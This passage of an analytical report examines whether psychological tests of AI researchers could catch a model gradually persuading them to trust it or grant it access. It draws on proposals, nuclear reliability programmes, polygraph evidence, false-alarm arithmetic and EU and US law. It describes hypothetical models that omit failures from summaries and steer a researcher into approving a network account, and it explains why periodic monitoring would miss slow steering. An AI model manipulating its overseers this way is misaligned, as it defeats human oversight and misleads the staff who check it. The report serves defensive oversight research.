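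This objection is strong for copying, and there is now much better evidence for the technical route than for the human one. But the simulated network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team. In AISI's own incident, monitoring software flagged an unusual transfer of data, and staff began reviewing it within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. A team used to asking the model about odd results might have asked it about the alert first. Misplaced trust can therefore still help a system that breaks in by technical means, by giving it more time before staff respond.

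The agent in the maintainer case had considerable technical skill too, and it turned to persuasion when it needed a person's approval. Future systems may need more approvals of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. Someone can usually still authorize exceptions to such controls.

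The objection hardly applies to one model influencing many people. A company distributes its models deliberately, so a biased model can reach millions of users without a break-in or a stolen copy. It only has to pass its tests, and the people who interpret those tests may have been reading its summaries for months.

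## The psychological tests proposed for researchers

A developer could also try testing the people who interpret a model's safety tests, in case they have come to trust the model too much. Three published proposals suggest something similar. The oldest is only a few lines in an academic paper and the other two are forum posts from 2025, so all three leave a developer many details to work out.

### Who takes the tests, and when

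Babcock and colleagues propose that a developer screen and train the few people who have direct contact with an AGI. They don't name a test, pass mark or schedule, but their list of human risks suggests what screening might look for. An employee might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons, outsiders might spy on a laboratory that has a working prototype, and people who know how much is at stake might make more mistakes under stress. A developer could ask candidates about their beliefs, investigate their contacts and test how they cope with pressure. These checks would not show whether the system had already fooled someone, which Babcock and colleagues discuss as a separate and more unusual risk.

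Kori's post is much more specific about timing, and proposes that everyone who talks with an AGI take tests of stress, fatigue and emotional stability before and after every session. A small AI system would also analyse their fleeting facial movements and involuntary bodily reactions, presumably including heart rate and sweating. The aim is to find changes too slight for the person or a colleague to notice. Kori would limit sessions to 30 minutes and contact to two hours a day, so anyone who used the full two hours would be tested at least eight times a day.

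Testing a researcher just before and just after a session helps isolate the session's effect, because a bad night's sleep affects both results. But this comparison is poorly suited to detecting gradual steering, because each day's first test already includes the effects of all the earlier days. Suppose a test measured a researcher's wariness of the model on a 100-point scale, and each session lowered it by 0.1 points. No test could register so small a change, yet 240 sessions over 60 working days would lower her wariness by 24 points. To detect this, the developer would have to compare her later results with her first ones, a step that Kori does not mention.

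Kori also doesn't explain what a developer should do after a bad result. If the researcher is only tired, she can go home, having lost an hour's work. If the model has been influencing her, someone may have to re-examine every judgement she has made about it over several months. The developer would need to decide in advance how to respond to each result, or people would probably choose the response that takes less work.

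Kori would replace everyone who works with the system, and everyone who reviews or audits the work, every two to three months, whatever the test results, because people get used to routine checks and stop noticing things. Rotation would also limit how long a model has to influence any one person. The invented researcher would have left at about the time the model suggested the network account. But her successor would inherit her notes on how reliable the model's summaries are, and might trust the model from the first day.

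The third proposal is an appendix to *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, whose author writes as niplav. It follows the personnel-security headings in a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology but skips a few, and niplav describes it as mostly a sketch. It applies only to "model whisperers", the designated staff who talk first with a newly trained model. Other employees may talk with the model only after the checks for dangerous persuasiveness have finished, and only if nobody has modified it since.

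A candidate for this job would need a personal and family history of good psychological health, low neuroticism (the tendency to worry and become distressed) and an ability to handle stress. Niplav adds two optional criteria, a small or non-existent online profile and an unusual background, which should both make it harder for a model to guess what a person is like. The company would rescreen the whisperers regularly, for example every three months, for psychological health and for what niplav calls alignment to the company's mission. Those who leave would have an exit interview about how favourably they regard AI, what good futures they imagine, and their loyalty to humanity and human values.

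Only the appendix's rules on conduct have stated consequences. A whisperer who seeks access to the company's infrastructure or the model's weights, or who tries to get around the limits on how much and in what form staff may talk with the model, loses the post within 24 hours. A designated manager must hear about the attempt within eight hours. The appendix sets neither a threshold nor a consequence for a bad result in the three-monthly screening. Earlier in the same post, niplav assumes that other people can't easily detect manipulation, but doesn't reconcile this with the screening. The screening makes more sense as a way to find people who have become unwell or unhappy and may therefore be easier to influence.

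The proposals in the two forum posts are also hard to combine. Kori would rotate people out of the role after two or three months, while niplav would never let a whisperer transfer to another job in the company, especially one that involves model weights or long-term strategy. A company that followed both would have to let each whisperer go after two or three months. If it had ten whisperer positions and replaced everyone every three months, it would need 40 people a year, all with a calm temperament and a healthy family, and niplav rules out hiring them from outside firms.

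### Vulnerability, tiredness and persuasion

These proposals include four kinds of measurement, and a poor result means something different for each.

| What the test measures | Examples from the proposals | What a poor result could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting traits | Neuroticism, family history, resistance to stress | The person may be easier to influence |
| Passing states | Stress, fatigue, facial movements, bodily reactions | Tiredness, illness or strong emotion |
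| Attitudes and loyalties | Commitment to the mission, views of AI, loyalty to humanity | Persuasion or an ordinary change of mind |
| Behaviour | Seeking access, avoiding limits on contact | Persuasion or ordinary rule-breaking |

Traits such as neuroticism usually change slowly in adults, so someone who took the same personality test before and after three months with a model would probably get similar results whether or not the model had persuaded her of anything. A trait test can therefore measure only how vulnerable someone is to manipulation, and only if the developer knows which traits make people vulnerable. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, note that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, are associated with a slightly higher risk that an employee will betray an organisation's trust. Martin is a former head of the British government's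 protective security agency, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. This weak association is a poor guide to the invented researcher, whose mistake was to trust a helpful tool too much. Selecting people with low neuroticism might even do harm in a case like hers, since a more anxious person might have kept checking every summary.

States such as stress and fatigue can change within an hour, so a test can detect changes during a session, but most of them have nothing to do with persuasion. A researcher may be tense because her code doesn't work, for example. A model that steers her by being useful would make her day easier, so her stress and fatigue scores might well improve over the three months.

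Kori's tests are more likely to detect manipulation by a model that frightens people or makes them feel guilty, because strong feelings can affect the face and the pulse. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, however, people changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. If that holds for researchers, a search for distress would mainly find attempts that were already failing. Measuring fatigue is still useful because a company could stop exhausted people from approving requests for access, whatever the cause of their exhaustion.

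Attitudes are more relevant to measure, because persuasion can change them directly. But niplav's question about the company's mission could easily miss manipulation. A researcher persuaded by the model may sincerely believe that giving it more freedom is the best way to serve the mission, and would then seem more committed than before. The exit interview covers more relevant topics, but if researchers are interviewed only when they leave, there are no earlier answers to compare with, and they have already made their decisions at the company.

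A narrow question would be more useful, and the developer would ask it from the first week. For example, a researcher might estimate the chance that the model would misuse an account on the internal network. If her estimate fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent in three months, and she had checked only the accuracy of the model's summaries, an interviewer could ask what had changed her mind. She might have a good reason. This kind of test also depends on honest replies, and it would miss cases like the 400 test runs, where nobody's attitude has to change.

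Behaviour can show the effects of persuasion even if the person isn't aware of them. However, the acts on niplav's list are serious and would come late in the process. In the invented case, the researcher showed an earlier sign when she stopped checking most of the summaries. A developer that recorded how often she opened the original logs could have noticed this, though the record would have looked the same for a colleague who was sensibly saving time. Keeping such records is hardly a psychological test, and is closer to the alternative of checking people's decisions directly.

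So only tests of attitudes and behaviour could in principle detect persuasion itself. Kori's tests, by far the most frequent, all measure temporary states. Niplav's list covers more, but of its two psychological checks before and during the job, one concerns health and the other involves questions about the mission.

Testing also creates a risk. Babcock and colleagues class personal details about the researchers as sensitive information because an AGI could use them to plan an attack, and niplav prefers people with little online presence for the same reason. A model could use a file of personality scores, family histories and daily emotional reactions to choose whom to approach, how and on which day. The company would have to keep the file off any computer that its models can reach, which would be difficult if an AI system analyses the results, as Kori suggests.

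### Reliability programmes for nuclear staff

Governments have long run similar programmes for people who could do enormous damage. The US Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers staff and contractors who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, or know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments.

Nobody may start such work without certification, which lasts at most 12 months. Each year the person's supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, a manager considers all the results, and a security specialist reviews their file. They take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A psychologist interviews them before they start and then every year, and gives them a written or similar psychological test at the start and every third year. This test must be scientifically validated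 to detect tendencies that suggest problems with reliability or judgement. Nobody appears to have validated a comparable test for influence by an AI.

The psychologist must also have a description of the person's duties before starting the evaluation. This seems a sensible rule for AI companies to copy, since testing cybersecurity and judging a model's honesty may require very different qualities.

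Much of the programme depends on colleagues, who must all report any behaviour, their own or one another's, that might suggest a reliability problem. They learn to look for signs such as deceit, unusual stress, breaches of safety procedure and marked changes in behaviour. A supervisor who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take them off the work immediately and inform management within 24 hours.

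This removal is temporary at first. The rules call it a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and it does not in itself affect their pay or benefits. Managers then investigate and either reinstate the person, continue the removal while someone resolves the concern, or begin to revoke the certification. They must resolve any doubt in favour of security and safety. A paid break with a chance of return probably makes people more willing to report a colleague, or themselves, than the dismissal within 24 hours that niplav proposes.

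The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) is a separate programme for US military personnel and relies less on scheduled tests. A certifying official, usually close to the unit's commander, interviews each candidate and then has to observe them frequently, also using reports from their peers. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and arrange a mental health consultation if something suggests they need one. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. When someone's duties prevent frequent observation, the official has to compensate with extra interviews, drug tests, or checks of medical, criminal and credit records.

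The criteria combine all four kinds of measurement. Members must have emotional stability, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty, and must do the job dependably. An official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time and a year in total. If the official decides to remove someone permanently, that person receives written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. The manual tells officials to make an overall common-sense judgement, with no deciding score, and an official can end a person's certification just because they have lost confidence in them.

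These programmes show that an employer can make intrusive checks a normal condition of a sensitive job and respond to a bad result promptly and in a fairly orderly way. They are weaker evidence that such checks would find a researcher whom a model has influenced. Nuclear material can't influence the people who guard it, so the programmes look for other sources of trouble, such as illness, alcohol, debt, crime or a foreign government. The invented researcher would show few signs of these. She is sober, productive and pleasant to work with, and her supervisor would probably give her an excellent review until she approves the account. Her enthusiasm for the work would count in her favour under the military criteria, whereas niplav would want to ask her about it.

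Yearly interviews could also miss three months of steering that began and ended between them. An AI company could interview researchers more often, but peer reports would still depend on colleagues being able to tell growing experience from growing dependence, and those colleagues may be using the same model.

One rule in the Department of Energy programme may be more useful to AI developers than any of its tests. Before officials add a new kind of job to the programme, they must look for physical or administrative controls that would make adding it unnecessary, and introduce them if practicable. At the invented researcher's company, the equivalent would be to ask why one person can grant a model an account on the internal network. Niplav's main recommendation follows the same logic. A whisperer who can't change permissions can't grant them to a model, so much less depends on the screening.

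The programme may not be permanent. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which the programme and many other regulations would expire unless the department extends them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless serious objections led the department to withdraw it. Most of the listed regulations were given one year before expiry, but the reliability programme was given five because the department judged that it helps protect staff, facilities, materials and information.

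### Checks before and after trust

Specialists in personnel security divide such measures by whether they come before or after the organisation gives someone access. Martin and Mercer call the first kind "pre-trust", such as background checks and interviews with candidates, and the second "in-trust", such as monitoring of computer use and confidential channels for reporting a worry about a colleague. Babcock and colleagues' screening and most of niplav's trait tests are pre-trust measures, while Kori's tests and niplav's quarterly screening are in-trust.

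The distinction matters because most known insiders, people who misuse the access an organisation has given them, turned against it after joining rather than arriving with hostile plans. A check made before someone is trusted can be correct about a person who turns later and still fail to prevent the harm. The problem is greater with influence by an AI model, which can't begin until the researcher starts using the model. Entry screening can at most select people who will be harder to influence.

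In-trust measures come at the right time, but there is little evidence for them. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes personnel security as an underdeveloped field in which many customs have little solid evidence behind them. Practitioners still struggle to find valid signs that someone is becoming a risk, even with decades of cases to study. There are no confirmed cases of a model steering a researcher into giving it dangerous access, so anyone designing a test for this would have to start without examples.

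Some of the usual measures also assume that the person knows they are doing something wrong. For instance, organisations try to deter insiders by making them feel they would be caught. This could discourage an employee who had secretly decided to release a model, but it would not affect the hypothetical researcher, who thinks she is following good practice.

Martin and Mercer write mainly about the AI system as an insider, but they describe something close to her case. They suggest that a system might get more access by telling a human manager that it needs the access to do its job. They also point out that because a model is usually accurate, people might not notice one very damaging falsehood. Their remedies, such as testing the system before giving it access and having other companies' models check its output, apply to the system and don't include examining the manager.

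The US government's definition of an insider threat is already broad enough to include the manager. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) explain in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that it covers people who use their authorised access to harm national security "wittingly or unwittingly". An official whom a model had fooled into leaking secrets would therefore count. The government continuously vets staff who hold security clearances, monitors their activity on classified networks, and approaches people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act.

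Many of those staff now work with AI models. Pistillo and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, report that the US military's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users and that some models run on classified networks. They recommend adapting the existing insider measures to the models by testing the models in hostile conditions, monitoring them and limiting what they can do. It is probably better to start with the models, since a developer can test one thousands of times without invading anyone's privacy. But this doesn't change how people are vetted, and continuous vetting would probably detect an arrest or a large debt much more easily than excessive trust in a chatbot.

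### What AI developers have to do now

No AI developer appears to have announced that it tests its staff for influence by its own models. A company might do so privately, but niplav wrote in July 2025 that most thinking about how to deal with a superhumanly persuasive source of information had come from fiction, and could name only Kori's post as a partial exception.

Developers' rules treat manipulation mainly as something a model might do to its users. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns what a model can do. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its rules on model behavior and customer use. Neither approach involves examining the people who work with a model before its release.

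The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer. Signing is voluntary, but companies that accept its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence on high-stakes decision-makers as well as on large populations. A researcher who can approve a model's release would arguably count as such a decision-maker, although the drafters may have been thinking of politicians and officials.

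Under the heading of insider threats, the code's signatories also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights of unreleased models. This pre-trust measure would have correctly cleared the invented researcher before she started work, because at that point she would still have sent the model's request to the security team.

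## Whether a psychological test could detect persuasion

A test in the hypothetical researcher's third month would have an advantage over a background check because the persuasion would already have begun. Whether the test detected it would depend on what the test measured. Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Shoe size, for example, can be measured reliably but is not a valid test of honesty. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's scientific review of lie detectors in security screening, concentrated on validity because a reliable test has little use without it.

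### Telling manipulation from learning

A researcher can be calm, healthy and sincere after a model has persuaded her, so a psychological test would have to look for a change in her opinions. But good researchers also change their minds when they get good evidence, and they should be less worried about a model after three months of clean results than they were on the first day.

Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misuse a network account, and three months later both say 2 per cent. The first has run 300 tests herself, in which the model could have misused an account and never did. If the tests were realistic, they suggest that it would do so less than about 1 per cent of the time. The second has only read the model's summaries of similar tests, and those summaries left out three failures. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire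 about their opinions.

An interviewer could ask researchers for their reasons, and each would probably make a good case. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts defended their choices with the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent, so asking people for their reasons is a poor way to find out where those reasons came from.

To tell the two researchers apart, the interviewer would have to know what evidence each had seen, whether it justified the change, and whether the model had held anything back. The last of these depends on what the model did, not on the researcher's state of mind. The researcher who doesn't know about the three failures can't report them, however skilfully someone questions her. An interviewer could learn about them from the logs, but then wouldn't need a psychological test to show that the model had held them back.

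A more modest test could look for unsupported trust, whatever its cause. Its questions might cover which of the model's claims a researcher has checked herself, what result would make her worry again, and whether she has also come to trust a second model that she doesn't use. If she has come to trust both, the cause is more likely to be something in the news or the office than the model she works with. Such questions might well distinguish the two researchers if they answered honestly, but they would also flag many people who had been too busy to check.

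Anyone who built such a test would have to show that it works by trying it on people a model has swayed and people it has not. Since there are no confirmed cases among researchers, a developer would have to create some, perhaps with an experiment like Anthropic's, in which a coin flip determined what the agent recommended. Even then, the developer could not be certain who had been swayed. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, about one in six of the decisions that matched its preference would have matched it anyway, and there is no way to tell which ones.

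Experiments may also make a test look more accurate than it is. Most studies of lie detectors use staged crimes, where lying has much milder consequences than in real life, and the National Research Council judged that these studies overestimate the method's accuracy.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a developer nevertheless builds a good test, which flags 80 per cent of the people the model has swayed (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those it has not (its specificity). The table compares a company that tests 1,000 staff with one that tests 20. In each, the model has swayed two of the people tested. The numbers of people are averages over many rounds, so they include fractions.

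| | 1,000 staff, 2 swayed | 20 staff, 2 swayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swayed people the test flags | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unaffected people the test flags | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 64% |
| Chance that a cleared person is swayed | 0.04% | 2.3% |

The test is equally good in both companies, but the base rate, the share of the tested group that the model has swayed, is 0.2 per cent in the large company and 10 per cent in the small one. A manager in the large company who treated every flag as proof would correctly identify one or two people and wrongly suspect about 50. In the small company, most flags would be right.

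Testing only a small exposed group, such as niplav's whisperers, makes a flag more reliable only if swayed people are more common in that group. Flags were right more often in the group of 20 because it included both swayed people. If the model had swayed only 0.2 per cent of that group too, a flag would again be right about 3 per cent of the time, and most rounds would have nobody to find. A developer can reasonably guess that people who spend all day with an untested model are at higher risk, but nobody has measured by how much. In a company where most engineers use the newest model, testing 20 of them would also miss anyone it had swayed among the rest.

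With only 20 people, a manager could talk to each of them at some length, so the test would save the least work in the group where its results are most trustworthy.

Even there, if the test's errors are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of catching both swayed people in one round. At least one would pass in more than a third of rounds, which matters a great deal if one person can approve a model's access alone.

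False alarms also add up when the test is repeated. With four rounds a year, and again assuming independent errors, the test would flag about 185 of the large company's 998 unaffected staff at least once. At the same error rate, an unaffected researcher who took Kori's eight tests a day would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each day. The developer would have to make each test much less sensitive or get used to ignoring the results.

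### Slow changes

Comparing a researcher's results with her own earlier ones avoids one source of false alarms, since some people are always trusting and others always anxious. But her scores will vary between sittings even if she hasn't changed, so the developer needs a rule for how large a change to take seriously.

Clinical psychologists often use the reliable change index, which divides the change in someone's score by the typical difference that random error alone would produce. They count the change as real if the result is above 1.96, which random error would cause only 5 per cent of the time. The typical difference is

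*s* × √2 × √(1 − *r*),

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people, and *r* is the test–retest reliability, the correlation between two sittings when nobody has changed. For a fairly good questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, this comes to 0.63 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 1.24 standard deviations.

Suppose a questionnaire measures trust in the model, with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A change then has to exceed 12.4 points to count. A researcher who started at the average could gain 12 points without reaching the threshold, even though she would now trust the model more than about 88 per cent of her colleagues did at the start.

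If her trust rises by 2 points a quarter, she will have gained 12 points after six quarters and still pass. She crosses the threshold in the seventh, 21 months after her first test. If the developer compares each result only with the previous one, the change is always 2 points and she never crosses it. Real scores are noisier, so chance could make the alarm come earlier or later. After six quarters, for example, comparing her result with her first would have a nearly even chance of raising an alarm. But each comparison of consecutive results would have only a one in 20 chance of raising an alarm about excessive trust, against one in 40 for a colleague whose trust had not changed.

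The developer could lower the threshold to 6.3 points and would then expect to catch her in the fourth quarter, but random error would also make about 16 per cent of unaffected staff look too trusting in every round. Comparing the average of four early tests with the average of four recent ones would work better. This halves the random error, so a change of only 6.2 points would trigger the original rule. That supports frequent testing like Kori's, although people who remember and repeat their earlier answers would make the average look more precise than it is.

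These tests require a baseline from before the influence began, which is hard to get from people who have used earlier models from the same company for years. A large change also doesn't show whether the change was justified, because the first researcher's well-founded confidence would cross the threshold as easily as the second's.

Comparing each researcher with her colleagues won't detect persuasion if they all change in the same way, because nobody will stand out. If the company recalculates its norm every year, the norm will shift with them and hide the change.

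On the same figures, the questionnaire looks more promising as a way to track a team's average. In a team of 25, random errors largely cancel out, and a change in the average counts as reliable at about 2.5 points if people's real changes are similar. The developer would therefore notice a shared drift of 2 points a quarter by the second quarter, even with an anonymous survey. Comparing the team with people who do similar work without the model could show whether opinions had shifted across the company for some other reason. This method would work for a model that had learned to please everyone, but it would be nearly useless against one that targeted a single person, because even a 20-point change in one researcher would move the team's average by less than a point.

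### What lie detectors have achieved

Governments have decades of experience using polygraphs to look for a few dangerous people among many harmless ones. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. US agencies have used it to screen their staff for spies.

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supports. If the threshold is low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it is high enough that only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

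The setting that catches eight spies clears only 84 per cent of loyal people, well below the 95 per cent in the example of the AI companies. At 84 per cent, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 3 to 1 per cent among the 1,000 staff and from 64 to 36 per cent among the 20.

The US Department of Energy cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. That spares many loyal people a test, but it would not have made the results trustworthy. Even if all ten of the Council's hypothetical spies were among 2,500 employees, a test with the same error rates would catch eight of them and wrongly fail about 398 loyal employees.

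The evidence behind these conclusions was weak. The Council found 57 studies good enough to use, all concerning specific incidents, such as whether someone had taken part in a staged crime. In those studies, polygraph tests distinguished lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what a person might be hiding and has to ask general questions. Two people who have committed the same minor breach may disagree about whether it counts. A question such as "Has the model influenced your judgement?" would be even vaguer, since everyone who uses a model for research should answer yes.

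The body's reactions are also ambiguous, because fear of failing can look like fear of being caught. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they believe the examiner already suspects them. Repeated tests for AI influence could easily make researchers believe this.

Even a perfect lie detector would clear the hypothetical researcher. Unlike a spy, who knows what he is hiding, she would believe her own denial that the model had manipulated her.

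### Faces and personality

Kori's proposed analysis of facial movements has a similar problem, because faces do not reliably show even emotion, let alone persuasion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for six common emotions and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger.

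*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that a later analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, found an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its expected expression. People feeling one of the emotions studied showed the expected expression only about 22 per cent of the time.

Software adds its own errors. It recognises posed, exaggerated expressions well but is less accurate with mild and natural ones, according to *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*. Someone reading test logs at a desk will probably show mostly mild ones. *More than just smiling* compared a commercial program, FaceReader, with trained human coders on 25 facial movements and found acceptable agreement on only 10. It also notes that such programs tend to miss minute movements,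 the ones Kori wants to detect, and can mistake shadows for muscle activity. Better cameras and software may fix some of these errors, but they would still measure only emotion.

Studies of known insiders give little more help. The United States has convicted somewhat more than 200 people of espionage-related offences since the Second World War, among over 20 million who held security clearances, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, even the good test described earlier would flag about 6,250 people for each spy it caught. There may be many uncaught spies, but even if there were ten times as many spies, the test would still flag over 600 people for each one it caught. Spies' motives have also varied, from greed to revenge to ideology, so it is hard to find one personality profile that fits them all. Job candidates can also hide their less attractive traits.

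Most harm by insiders comes from careless or overloaded people who mean well. The invented researcher is more like them than like a spy, so her workload and lack of time for checking may be the more useful warning signs.

### Costs for the people tested

A researcher could lose her job because of a false alarm, and at any realistic base rate, most people who lost their jobs over a test result would be innocent. The National Research Council warned that screening could lower morale and drive away people with scarce skills. AI researchers have such skills, and many could find another job quickly.

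Testing opinions could do subtler harm. Some researchers will conclude, for good reasons, that a model is safer than their colleagues think, or that it deserves moral consideration. If the company treats these opinions as symptoms of manipulation, researchers will learn to keep them private, and colleagues will lose the chance to challenge those opinions. Researchers would also answer the test less honestly, which would make it worse at detecting real influence.

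A manager eager to release a model could also dismiss a worried researcher by saying that the model had frightened or manipulated her during testing. She would struggle to disprove this, because sincere concern looks much the same whatever caused it. A developer could reduce this danger by letting someone with no part in the release decision see the psychological test results, and by forbidding anyone to cite a flagged result as a reason to reject what a researcher says.

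Mental health tests also lead people to hide distress. In the United States, officials deny or revoke a security clearance solely on psychological grounds for only about 5 in every 100,000 people, yet fear and stigma still discourage some from seeking treatment and lead others to conceal it on official forms. Under niplav's proposal, a whisperer with depression would have a similar reason to avoid a doctor. She might then become lonelier and more tired, and spend more of her day talking to the model.

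### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act would prevent a developer from using parts of Kori's proposal on staff in Europe. The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44* justifies the ban by citing the weak science behind such systems, their intrusiveness and the imbalance of power between employers and staff.

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on emotion recognition at work covers inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice, heartbeat and the way someone types. It applies to job candidates too. Fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so software that only looked for tiredness would fall outside the ban. So would software that analysed the content of a researcher's messages to the model.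 The ban would not cover an interview with a human psychologist, because the interview doesn't use AI, although data protection law would still limit how the employer could use the notes.

A developer might argue that it needs emotion recognition for safety because an escaped model could endanger lives. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the safety exception covers life and health but not property, and that the system must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A tool that reads emotions unreliably to detect persuasion, which may cause no emotion, would probably fail that requirement. Calling the tool a welfare measure wouldn't help either. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain illegal.

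The guidelines make an exception for emotion recognition used in an employee's own training, if the personnel department never sees the results and they don't affect the person's job. A researcher could perhaps use such a tool privately to notice when a conversation with a model had upset her, but her employer could not use it for screening.

American law restricts medical tests of employees. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can generally require one only if it reasonably believes, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition prevents the employee from doing the job or makes them a direct threat. This standard is explained in *Questions and Answers* from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these rules. The protection covers every employee, with or without a disability, according to the employers' guide *Employee Medical Exams and Disability-Related Inquiries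 under the ADA*.

Only some psychological tests are medical in this sense. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor gives tests of personality traits such as honesty as an example of what the rules permit, but tests that look for mental impairments count as medical examinations. A questionnaire about trust in a model would therefore probably be lawful, but screening every whisperer's psychological health every three months would be much harder to justify. The direct-threat rule fits this case badly because being persuaded by a chatbot is not a medical condition.

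Employers may require medical examinations for some jobs that affect public safety, and the Job Accommodation Network's *Medical Inquiry in Response to an Accommodation Request* mentions police officers and firefighters. A developer could argue that people who test dangerous models belong in the same category. But the nuclear reliability programme is based on a specific federal regulation, and an AI company that introduced similar checks on its own would have a much weaker legal basis.

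### How defenders of testing can reply

Defenders can answer the base-rate problem by making a flag nearly harmless. If a flag leads only to an hour's conversation, one interviewer could handle the large company's 52 flags in less than two weeks per round, which would be worth the time if it prevented a catastrophe. The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

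Further investigation helps only if it is more accurate than the test. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a better one for patients who test positive, but the Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. For AI influence, investigators who interviewed a researcher might hear little more than the sincere and sensible reasons she had already given in the questionnaire. They would learn more by comparing her work with the original logs, but they could do that without testing her first.

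A second psychological test could be given to the people the first had flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, the share of correct flags in the large company would rise from 3 to 34 per cent, but the chance of catching a swayed person would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. In practice the share of correct flags would probably rise less, because two questionnaires about trust would both misjudge the person with good reasons for her confidence.

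Testing might also deter people or encourage them to confess, even if it detects little. The Council thought polygraph screening probably had some of these effects, but they depend on what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. Predictable checks can also lose their effect, and some convicted American spies said they had treated the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity.

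A test can't deter a researcher who doesn't know she is doing anything wrong. It might prompt a confession in a case like blaked's, where someone noticed a growing attachment to a chatbot and could have told an interviewer about it. A regular private conversation with a trusted colleague would offer the same chance to confess without scoring the researcher.

The case for early support is stronger. In a 2021 survey by 1Password, which sells password-management software, 59 per cent of burnt-out employees followed their company's security rules, compared with 80 per cent of others. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and a survey can't show that burnout caused the difference. Still, tired people plausibly check less, and a developer can give them rest without knowing whether a model has influenced them. Such support works better if it is confidential and voluntary, which makes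 it less useful for screening but gives people much less reason to hide distress.

Even a gentle programme can do harm if people trust it too much. The National Research Council worried that officials who trusted the polygraph would relax other precautions. At an AI company, a release committee might hear that everyone who worked on the safety tests had passed a psychological assessment, and look less closely at the tests. The committee would then trust the invented researcher's report more than it should.

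## Testing decisions instead of states of mind

Before relying on that report, a release committee would do better to ask how much its conclusions depend on an AI assistant's suggestions. A developer can measure this from people's decisions, without asking about their feelings or loyalties. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that AI systems' preferences could otherwise determine decisions even in AI safety research, and they call for ways to measure how much experts defer to AI.

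People's opinion of an AI can differ from how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. The paper therefore records people's opinion of the AI, their awareness of its influence and the change in their decisions as separate outcomes.

### Judgements before and after advice

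The simplest design is to have a researcher write down her answer before she consults the model and again afterwards. For numerical estimates, a common measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from her first answer to the model's answer that she covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a model would misuse a network account at 20 per cent, the assistant suggests 5 per cent, and she settles on 14. She has moved 6 of the 15 points towards the assistant's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.4. For choices between fixed options, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's.

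A weight of 0.4 is ordinary. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave forecasts from a personal AI an average weight of 0.41 and those from a human expert 0.44, so a manager who treated all movement as a warning would also be suspicious of helpful colleagues. The measure is also unreliable when the two answers are close. If the assistant says 19 per cent and she moves from 20 to 16, her weight is 4. The paper therefore excludes gaps of less than five units and limits the weights to between 0 and 1.

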